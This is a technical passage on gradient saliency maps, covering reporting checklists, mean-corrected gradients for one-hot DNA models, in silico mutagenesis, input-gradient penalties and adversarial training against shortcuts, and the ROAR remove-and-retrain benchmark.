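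The 78 participants with impairments, most of them colour-blind, reported lower confidence, more effort and less efficient processing. The efficiency gap between the groups was 0.25 for BWR, 0.52 for Cividis and 0.69 for Coolwarm, where 0 means no difference. Cividis has no neutral middle colour, which may make signed maps harder to interpret. The result is a good reason to test a colour scale with its intended viewers, but the group was too small and varied to conclude that Cividis is worse.

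### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. One item covers most of this section: whether the scores are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured. For another person to reproduce a gradient map, its publisher needs to state:

- the trained model, the input and its preprocessing, and the output and class whose gradient the map shows;
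- the method, including any changes to the backward pass, any multiplication by the input, and the software version;
- for averaged maps, the noise level, the number of copies, the random seed, and whether absolute values or squares come before or after averaging;
- the rule for combining colours, the clipping limit, the scaling and the width of any blur, in the order applied, and whether the limits come from one image or a whole set;
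- the colour scale with its numerical range, and the strength of any overlay.

Preprocessing also affects the map, because rescaling a colour channel changes its derivative. For averaged maps, the averaging settings can matter as much as the display. In the CLEVR-XAI tests, SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies of each image and 5% noise. With at most 100 copies and at least 10% noise, the share of the map's total value that fell on the correct object would have been at least 0.10 lower.

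Evaluation scores that involve random sampling also need a seed. In the benchmark that used min–max scaling, vanilla gradients and guided backpropagation had identical insertion and deletion scores for one network on breast images, but their infidelity scores were 0.246 and 0.175. The network was a transformer and probably had no ReLUs. If so, the two maps were identical, and the whole difference came from random sampling in the infidelity measure.

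Publishing the original signed derivatives as a data file lets others redo every later step. The caption can then be short: "This map shows the gradient of the predicted class's logit. We summed absolute values over red, green and blue, clipped the sums at this image's 99th percentile and divided by that value. We added no blur or overlay. Black is 0 and white is 1."

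## Gradient maps for DNA sequence models

Neural networks can predict from a stretch of DNA whether a certain protein binds to it or how active a nearby gene is. Gradient maps of these networks have a source of noise that gradient maps for photographs don't have, because each position in DNA holds one of four bases and can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

### One-hot DNA and what biologists want from a map

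DNA is a chain built from four bases, A, C, G and T. One-hot encoding turns each base into four numbers, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). A 200-base sequence becomes a 200 by 4 table, and its input gradient is a table of the same size.

Biologists mainly want a map to show where transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes on and off, bind to DNA. Each factor tends to bind to versions of a short sequence called a motif. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) lists more than 2,500 recurring motifs. To find motifs, researchers usually multiply the gradient by the one-hot input, which keeps only the derivative for the observed base, and look for runs of high scores.

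They also want to know the effect of a variant, a change from one base to another. For example, researchers at the Broad Institute used the Atlas to find an overlooked variant among patients with unsolved rare diseases. The variant affects DNM1, a gene linked to severe epilepsy, by creating a false splice site, and laboratory screens supported this prediction.

### Why part of the gradient is arbitrary

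The four numbers at each position are never negative and always sum to 1, so they lie on a simplex. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) pointed out in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that all training and test sequences lie there. A network can therefore behave in any way off the simplex without losing accuracy.

To see what this does to the gradient, add the following term to a network's output at one position:

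c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes. But all four derivatives at that position rise by c, which can be any number. The softmax shift in an earlier section works similarly.

Some of this arbitrary part probably comes from the random starting weights. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger starting weights led to larger off-simplex gradients. This fits the earlier point that plain gradient descent leaves first-layer weights at their random starting values in directions perpendicular to the data. In a filter for one-hot DNA, the four inputs at every position sum to 1, so plain gradient descent never changes how much the sum of the four weights differs between positions. Majdandzic and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately, so this is only a rough account of their networks.

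### Subtracting the mean

The correction removes the component of the gradient that points off the simplex.

1. Any move along the simplex keeps the total at 1, so the four changes sum to zero.
2. The unit vector at right angles to all such moves is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1).
3. The component of the gradient G along n is (G·n)n. Each of its four entries is a quarter of the sum of the derivatives, which is their mean μ.
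4. Subtracting this component gives G_corrected = G − μ, separately at each position.

Take two positions that both contain an A:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, gradient | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Position 1, corrected | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Position 2, gradient | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Position 2, corrected | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At position 1 the mean is 0.85. The component along n has length 1.7 and the whole gradient has length 1.715, so the gradient makes an angle of about 82.5 degrees with the simplex. At position 2 the mean is already zero.

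The correction doesn't change the differences between bases. Replacing A with G at position 1 should still raise the output by about 0.1 (1.0 − 0.9 before the correction, 0.15 − 0.05 after). But the score of the observed base drops from 0.9 to 0.05. Before the correction, position 1 looks almost twice as important as position 2. Afterwards it has a tenth of position 2's score, which makes more sense, since no mutation at position 1 would change the output much.

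The corrected score is also gradient times input with an explicit reference of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), a position where all four bases are equally likely. Equal weights are convenient, but any reference that sums to 1 would remove the arbitrary part. In a genome where A and T each make up 30% of the bases, for example, a matching reference would give position 1 a score of 0.06 instead of 0.05.

Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, not the space between them, so Majdandzic and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the remaining component as supported by data. Adding x_A(1 − x_A) to the output changes no prediction, since the term is zero when x_A is 0 or 1. But at position 1 it lowers the derivative for A from 0.9 to −0.1. The estimated effect of replacing A with C then goes from −0.1 to 0.9, although the true effect is unchanged, and subtracting the mean can't correct this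 error.

### Tests of the correction

To measure the benefit on sequences with known motifs, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial sequences, each 200 bases long. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs from a pool of ten, which covered five proteins in both reading directions. The motifs in the negative sequences came from a separate pool of 100. The group trained four types of convolutional network, each from 50 random starts. The networks were either shallow or deep, with either ReLUs or exponential functions in the first layer.

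The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the known motifs on all three of the group's measures, for vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and expected gradients (which average Integrated Gradients over several reference sequences). One of the measures, cosine similarity, was almost certain to improve. The group subtracted 0.25 from the known base probabilities, so the correct values at each position sum to zero. Removing the mean from a map then leaves its dot product with the correct values unchanged but shortens the map's vector, which raises any positive similarity. The other two measures, based on whether observed bases inside motifs score higher than those outside, are better evidence because the correction could have made them worse.

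The group also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex. Most angles were small, which they took as a sign that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex. However, three of the four dimensions lie along the simplex, so a gradient in a random direction would usually have a small angle too. The last column gives the shares that random directions would produce.

| Angle off the simplex | Measured share of positions | Random directions |
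|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

The measured shares are close to what chance would produce, except for a possible excess of very large angles. The off-simplex component appears to be about as large as a typical component along the simplex, so there is little sign that training suppresses it.

Nobody knows the correct map for real data, so in ten experiments on where particular proteins bind, the group used the average gradient map of 50 slightly different networks as a stand-in. Where angles were large, the correction improved the scores inside motifs and reduced spurious scores in the background. This test also somewhat favours the correction, because correcting two maps can never move them further apart.

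The remaining tests were visual and covered networks that predict how strongly a sequence activates genes, how accessible DNA is in 161 cell types and tissues, and how accessibility varies along a sequence. Motifs looked cleaner after the correction, and the difference was more noticeable for networks that predicted at a coarse resolution. But for these networks the group chose sequences with large angles and a compelling motif after correction, so the pictures don't show the correction's typical effect.

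Majdandzic and colleagues caution that the correction removes only off-simplex noise. Its effect can be subtle even where the angle is large, often because the scores there are small. The largest changes occur where all four derivatives have the same sign, as at position 1. The researchers rarely saw the correction make a map worse, and they recommend always applying it. It takes one line of code and leaves every estimated mutation effect unchanged.

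### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis measures the effects of variants directly. At each position, a program substitutes each of the three other bases in turn, reruns the network and records how the output changes. *Basset* (2016) summarised each position with a loss score, the largest drop in output, and a gain score, the largest rise. A high loss score marks a motif that a mutation would damage. Every altered input is a valid DNA sequence, so the network's behaviour off the simplex does not affect the result.

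*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) calls this the gold standard for scoring mutations by computer, but it takes 3L extra runs for a sequence of length L. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, estimated the same effects from a single gradient. A mutation from base b to base b′ lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives

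effect of b → b′ ≈ G_b′ − G_b

For position 1, the estimated effects of replacing A are −0.1 for C, 0.1 for G and −0.2 for T. Researchers turn such effects into a score for the observed base by averaging them, counting the observed base as 0, and reversing the sign. Here that gives 0.2/4 = 0.05, the same as the corrected gradient. Sasse and colleagues show that the two are always equal. This gives the corrected score a biological meaning that the geometric argument doesn't provide. The score is three-quarters of the average estimated loss when another base replaces the observed one.

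They tested the approximation on a network that reads 251 bases and predicts DNA accessibility in 81 types of mouse immune cell. Over 9,158 regions from a chromosome left out of training, the estimated and actual mutation effects had an average correlation of 0.7. The raw gradient consistently did worse. The time saved grows quickly with length, as these times for ten sequences show:

| Sequence length | In silico mutagenesis | Gradient estimate |
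|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 s | 0.13 s |
| 1,000 | 22.41 s | 0.15 s |
| 5,000 | 238.41 s | 0.23 s |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 s | 0.75 s |

Sasse and colleagues consider a correlation of 0.7 sufficient for finding motifs and predicting variant effects, because in silico mutagenesis itself correlated at only 0.58 between networks trained from different random starts. The comparison is fair if the goal is to learn about biology, since the starting weights then affect the results more than the approximation does. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know what one particular network predicts for one variant, because a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

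The approximation got worse late in training, with the correlation falling from a peak of 0.85 after seven passes through the data to 0.71 when the network predicted best. Some changes to the training raised the correlation but made predictions worse. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple effects of single bases and later learns interactions that a linear estimate misses. They propose using disagreement between the two methods to find sequences with strong interactions. Using ReLUs throughout the network also lowered the correlation, to 0.61, without hurting predictions.

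In silico mutagenesis computes the effect of each mutation on the network's output exactly, but it changes only one base at a time, so it can miss two motifs that can substitute for each other, like the redundant features in the section on saturation.

### Current practice

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) uses in silico mutagenesis for its main examples. AlphaGenome is a network that reads a million bases and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement for human DNA. One example is an insertion that activates the cancer gene TAL1 in some leukaemias. In the normal sequence, no mutation within 40 bases of the site had a predicted effect on the gene. In the patients' version, the map showed a new motif for the protein MYB, which earlier laboratory work had also found, and a second motif nearby whose role is not yet known.

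One reason for this choice is that a backward pass gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every base, while one rerun gives the effect of one mutation on every output. Reruns therefore become more attractive when a model has thousands of outputs. AlphaGenome takes less than a second per variant, and Google DeepMind has now computed its predictions for all 9 billion possible single-base changes in the human genome, which it calls in silico mutagenesis of the entire human genome. At a full second each, these predictions would take one processor about 285 years. The speed of gradients no longer matters much to AlphaGenome's users for these variants, but it still matters for designed sequences and for other networks.

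AlphaGenome's software also subtracts the mean mutation effect at each position and by default shows only the observed base, according to Google DeepMind's documentation page *alphagenome.interpretation.ism.ism_matrix*. Mutation effects have no off-simplex noise to remove, so the subtraction only turns them into a score for the base that is present.

Even exactly computed mutation effects describe the network's behavior rather than the cell's. The AlphaGenome team compared the model's predictions with laboratory experiments that had tested every mutation in short stretches of DNA. The correlation was 0.57 using predicted accessibility in the matching cell type, and 0.65 when a regression combined several kinds of prediction across all cell types.

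Among researchers who still use gradients, practice varies. Some teams with very long input sequences subtract the mean as a routine part of gradient times input. Others leave it out, and how much that matters depends on how they reduce the four derivatives to one score. For position 1, the common rules give:

| Score for position 1 | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for the observed base | 0.9 | 0.05 |
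| Sum of absolute values | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest absolute value | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times the difference from a C, summed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* uses the derivative for the observed base, computed with the Captum library. *Machine learning reveals sequence and genomic context features underlying Alu-specific effects* studies how repeated sequences affect DNA folding, and sums the absolute values of the uncorrected gradient. With either method, an arbitrary constant can raise a position's score.

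*Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* tests gradients on networks that predict each base from the others. For each pair of positions, it takes the largest absolute value among the 16 derivatives that link their bases. The off-simplex part of the gradient can also inflate this value, so two positions may seem dependent even when no mutation at one would change the prediction at the other.

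The last row of the table needs no correction, because the difference between two one-hot vectors sums to zero and cancels any constant. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses expected gradients with ten shuffled copies of each sequence as references. These references are one-hot too, so the constant cancels if the user adds up all four scores at a position, but not if the user keeps only the score for the observed base. This may be why Majdandzic and colleagues found that the correction also improved expected gradients.

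## Training with penalties on the input gradient

Subtracting the mean from a DNA map removes an unwanted part of the gradient after training. A developer can also penalise unwanted gradients during training, which changes the network itself. This is usually done to stop the network from relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray. A gradient map may show that a network relies on the tag, but it doesn't correct the problem.

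### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained classifiers with a loss of three terms:

loss = −Σ_n log p_n,correct + λ1 Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ2 Σ_i θ_i²

- The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training examples n. It rewards right answers.
- The second term penalises the wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d as irrelevant for example n, and 0 otherwise. At each marked feature, the term takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities of all classes k and squares it.
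- The third term is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights θ_i.

The marks can differ between examples, so they can cover a shortcut that appears in a different place in each image. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients at irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients at relevant ones should be.

Summing over classes may look odd, but it keeps the penalty from fading on confident predictions. In the small network from the first section, the gradient of class B's log-probability is about (0.0027, 0.0009). For the sum over both classes, it is

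(p_A − p_B) × (3, 1) ≈ (−2.99, −1.00)

If x1 is marked, the squared derivative is about 9 with the sum, but less than 0.00001 with B's log-probability alone. The sum can also miss a network's dependence on a marked input, because its gradient is zero for any network when all classes are equally likely. Ross and colleagues found the sum slightly more stable than the predicted class's log-probability, though the results were comparable.

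The strength λ1 is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that relies on it will still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about equal in size, which in most of their experiments meant λ1 = 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the network did no better than guessing.

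### Differentiating through a gradient

The penalty contains the input gradient, and training requires the derivative of that penalty with respect to the weights. Computing this derivative takes three steps.

1. Run the network forward and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Run backpropagation to the input, keep a record of every operation, and square the derivatives at the marked features.
3. Run backpropagation a second time, through the recorded operations of both earlier passes, to the weights.

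A single unit with output v × ReLU(wx + b) has input derivative vw while it is active, so the penalty is (vw)². The derivatives of the penalty are 2vw² for v, 2v²w for w, and 0 for b. The penalty therefore shrinks the two weights but does not change b, which determines where the ReLU switches off. With tanh in place of the ReLU, the slope depends on b, and the penalty also pushes the unit towards the flat ends of its range. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, similarly warns that the choice of activation function can strongly affect this kind of training.

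The name "double backpropagation" comes from Drucker and LeCun, who in the early 1990s penalised the derivatives of the loss with respect to all input features to help networks generalise. According to Etmann, they derived the formulas for one hidden layer, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports that they had to calculate the gradients by hand. Software now does this automatically, but double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch in the experiments Ross and Doshi-Velez reported in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes a less compute-intensive substitute for penalties on all features. The method finds the direction of the gradient, takes a small step that way, and measures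 how much the loss changes, which needs only two ordinary backward passes.

### Experiments with known shortcuts

Ross and colleagues first used images of 5 by 5 pixels that two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. An ordinary network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples, 5% of the dataset, the network switched to the top-row rule. If every training batch included some marked examples, 50 were enough. With some marked examples but too few for a full switch, networks learned a mixture of both rules.

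The group identified the rule from where the largest gradients lay, which is weak evidence because the penalty acts on those gradients. Decoy MNIST is a better test. Each digit image has a gray square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so it reveals the answer, but in the test images the shade is random. Without the penalty, a small network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% in testing. With the penalty and the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy was 96%, the same as on ordinary MNIST, so it had evidently stopped relying on the squares.

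Another test combined measurements of tumours with four unrelated measurements of iris flowers that also predicted the label. Removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. A penalised network's accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

### Finding other models without annotations

If nobody knows which features are shortcuts, the same loss can produce a series of models for an expert to compare.

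1. Train a network with no marks.
2. For each training example, mark every feature whose gradient is at least a set fraction, often 0.67, of that example's largest.
3. Train a new network with these marks.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the marks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the maps stop changing.

On the coloured images, the second network learned the top-row rule. The third did no better than guessing, but its penalty was so strong that it might have failed even if another rule remained. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the baseline accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had started using the squares again.

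The procedure can also fail at the start. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a case where either of two features was enough to separate two classes. The first network used both, so the procedure marked both and left the second network no feature to use. Ross instead trains several networks at once and penalises the squared cosine similarity between their gradients. Two networks trained this way each used a different feature.

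### Does a small gradient mean an unused feature?

Ross and colleagues assume that constraining an explanation constrains the behaviour it describes. For a linear model this is true, because the gradient is the weight vector, and a weight of zero means that the feature has no effect. (That isn't always desirable. Marking the traffic microphone from the section on filters as irrelevant would stop the model from cancelling noise.)

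For a non-linear model the assumption can fail completely. Suppose a marked feature x is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5)

This function is 0 up to x = 0.45, rises to 1 at x = 0.55, and stays there. Its derivative is zero at every training example, so the penalty is zero however large λ1 is, even though the output depends only on x. The function f(x) = x gives the same outputs at 0 and 1, but its derivative is 1 at both, so its penalty is higher. Saturation is again the problem, because it lets training lower the penalty without reducing the output's dependence on x.

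Weight decay discourages a steep step, since a slope of 10 requires large weights. But a gentle ramp between inputs 0.01 and 0.99 has a slope of only 1.02 and also avoids the input-gradient penalty. Weight decay is better at preventing such solutions when the data are spread out, because the flat parts must then be wider and the climb between them steeper.

Decoy MNIST has such a loophole in principle, because the squares take only ten shades in training and a staircase function could read the digit from the shade with zero gradient at each one. The test accuracy shows that the trained network hadn't learned such a function. Larger penalties seem to make such solutions more likely. In a small network with two input features, Ross found that a penalty much larger than the cross-entropy pushed training towards regions where it could set gradients to zero, usually near the edge of the data.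 Penalising second derivatives avoided this in his example, but computing them exactly is impractical for photographs.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem by training a small network on two features, one of them marked as irrelevant. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran parallel to the irrelevant feature's axis near each training point, as the penalty requires, but curved overall, so the network still used that feature. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved, for Gaussian process regression, that fixing the derivative with respect to the irrelevant feature at zero at every training point doesn't make the output independent of that feature. The feature's remaining influence becomes small only if the model strongly favours smooth functions, which also limits what it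 can learn from the relevant features.

### Changing the feature instead of penalising its gradient

A more direct approach is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the same answer. Changing x from 0 to 1 without changing the label would immediately expose the step function. But the change must be large enough, because shifts of up to 0.4 from either data point never reach the slope.

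Heo and colleagues tried several versions. One uses projected gradient descent, a series of gradient steps, to search for the most damaging change. Another, interval bound propagation, calculates limits on how far any permitted change could move the logits. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images, such as the digit a network recognises least often. Their version of Decoy MNIST is harder than the original because the decoy fills half the image and changes sides at random.

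| Training | Decoy MNIST (harder version) | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Changing the features did better than the penalty alone on all three datasets, but combining the two made by far the biggest difference on the decoy images. Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients to find out why. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still a quarter of the gradient in the digit half, because the penalty had flattened the network's response to the whole image. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was much larger, at 6.7, but only a twentieth of the digit's. A small gradient at a marked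 feature is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the gradients elsewhere.

Perturbation works less well when many irrelevant features carry the same information. Suppose D irrelevant features all equal the target y, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model then gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 with a hundred, because averaging a hundred noisy copies removes most of the noise.

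Half the non-cancerous skin images used for training contain a coloured patch, so an ordinary network tends to misclassify harmless lesions without one. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on these lesions from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, so a doctor might well prefer the original network.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest gradient found in a neighbourhood of each example, where only the marked features vary. The penalty therefore also applies to the step if the neighbourhood reaches its slope. On the original Decoy MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 94.7% with the best neighbourhood version. Using SmoothGrad in the penalty gave 85.3%, no better than the plain gradient. On the plant images,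 the neighbourhood version reached 82.3%, compared with 64.8% for the original penalty, whose results varied widely between runs.

Exact maximisation over a neighbourhood is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. As written, their formulas measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood but omit the gradient's size. They would therefore not penalise a linear dependence on the shortcut, because its gradient is constant. The good results suggest that their code also penalises the size.

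### Penalising every feature

If someone marks every feature as irrelevant, the penalty favours small gradients everywhere. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this on digits and letters, penalising the loss gradient as Drucker and LeCun had done. The penalised networks' gradient maps looked smoother and more interpretable. In principle, a network can shrink the loss gradient just by becoming more confident, but the penalised networks gave the other classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

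The penalised networks also resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. When the researchers attacked the penalised networks directly, the altered images looked more like the intended wrong answer. Eleven people named that answer as the most plausible label for 16.4% of altered MNIST digits, against 2.0% for an ordinary network. The gap was smaller on photographs of house numbers, at 46.3% for the penalised network and 40.0% for the ordinary one.

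Requiring small input gradients everywhere restricts what a network can learn. In linear regression, the gradient of the prediction is the weight vector, so penalizing it is the same as ridge regression, the standard method of penalizing squared weights. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) notes this equivalence and proves that, for kernel models, a stronger penalty always increases the training error. A model with a larger training error can still predict better on new data, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* reports consistent gains on several image tasks. By contrast, Srinivas and Fleuret's penalty on gradient length slightly reduced accuracy.

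### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reaches a similar result by a different route. For each training image, it searches for the small change that increases the loss most, and then trains the network on the altered image. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

largest loss ≈ loss + ε × Σ_i |∂loss/∂x_i|

For small ε, adversarial training is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the absolute derivatives of the loss. Penalties on absolute values tend to push many of the derivatives close to zero, which helps explain why the resulting maps are sparse.

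*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* measured these effects with vanilla gradient maps on three datasets. It also introduces a block that blurs the activations after the network's first layers. Sparsity in the table is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if one pixel has nearly all of the total score. Output instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, among nearby inputs that the network assigns to the same class.

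| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, with blur | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, with blur | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
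| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, with blur | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Maps became much sparser on the first two datasets and hardly changed on Imagenette, where the attacks could change each pixel only about 1/25 as much. Adding random noise to the images also changed the maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of ordinary ones.

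The rise in output instability comes partly from the measure, although the paper treats it as a drawback of adversarial training. The measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, which adversarial training reduces. If the change in the map falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the change in the logits falls from 1 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the map has become more stable. Sparse maps also contain many scores near zero, for which even a tiny change is large in relative terms.

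In a survey, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated the cleaner maps higher. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that a map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 after adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. The students saw Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, on which the networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary ones.

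### Has the explanation improved, or the model?

A gradient penalty or adversarial training changes the network, but the map is still the exact gradient of the network's output. Ross describes the aim as optimising models to have simpler explanations, rather than simplifying the explanations of a fixed model as SmoothGrad does. He and Doshi-Velez object that smoothing can hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Penalising the gradient for every feature or training adversarially reduces that sensitivity, so the cleaner map reflects a real change in behaviour. But the new map doesn't help someone who needs to explain the original network, and whether the new network is better depends on how much accuracy its user will give up for resistance to attack.

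Penalising the gradient on marked features makes the map poor evidence of whether the network uses them. Training has optimised the map to be dark in the marked places, so a dark patch there may mean that the network ignores the shortcut, or only that small changes there barely affect its output. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, measured how far the map can improve without a matching drop in reliance on the shortcut. They pasted clothing pictures onto photographs and added a shortcut to the training images: a coloured square, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. Penalties on the map raised the share of its total that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut was made random. Adding training pictures with everything but the clothing removed improved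 accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

Even these small gains are optimistic estimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. Several factors probably explain why the gains are smaller than the 41-point gain on Decoy MNIST. The newer averages include weak shortcuts, which leave little to correct, and the main results come from an 18-layer network, which can represent far more complicated functions than the small network of Ross and colleagues. The penalties compared better with the masked pictures when the shortcut was the tint, which no mask can cut out.

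A developer can check a penalised network without using its gradients by giving each test image the shortcut of a different class and measuring the accuracy. For the step function, this means changing x from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

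## Retraining tests of whether large gradients mark useful pixels

Swapping shortcuts between images works only if someone already suspects a particular shortcut. For most photographs, nobody knows which pixels a network uses, so researchers check a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest. This tests the assumption that pixels with larger input gradients matter more to the prediction. Saturation and suppressor variables can make that assumption fail, but it might still hold well enough in ordinary image classifiers.

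### Why the network needs retraining

The test that needs the least compute replaces the top-ranked pixels with gray and reruns the same network. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of useful pixels, or it may be the gray patches, which were absent from the training images.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, shows how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch on photographs masked in the same way, reached 63.5%. The masked photographs still contained most of the information, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because they looked unfamiliar.

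The group also built an artificial dataset with 16 features. Only four carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. They fitted a linear model and masked the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until they began masking the informative features.

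The 12 features resemble the traffic microphone in the section on filters. The fixed model uses them to cancel the noise, whereas a retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with one another. So the fixed model depended on features that the retrained one does not need. Retraining removes the confusion about gray holes, but the test then measures which inputs hold information about the label that the other inputs lack, rather than which inputs the original model depends on.

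### The ROAR benchmark

The benchmark, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps.

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. For each level, train a new network from random weights on the masked training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test images, and average over five training runs.

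A good map should make accuracy fall faster than a random ranking does. Sarpong and Commey consider this test among the more defensible because it controls for the change in the data, although every point on the curve requires a full training run.

Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). On clean images, the networks were 84.5% accurate on Food 101 and 66.7% on Birdsnap. The group also ran the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy means a better ranking. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

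| Ranking | Food 101, top 10% masked | Top 50% masked | Top 90% masked | Only top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% masked | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge detector | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Vanilla gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
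| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 | 73.1 | 12.4 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 | 74.2 | 9.2 | 55.0 |

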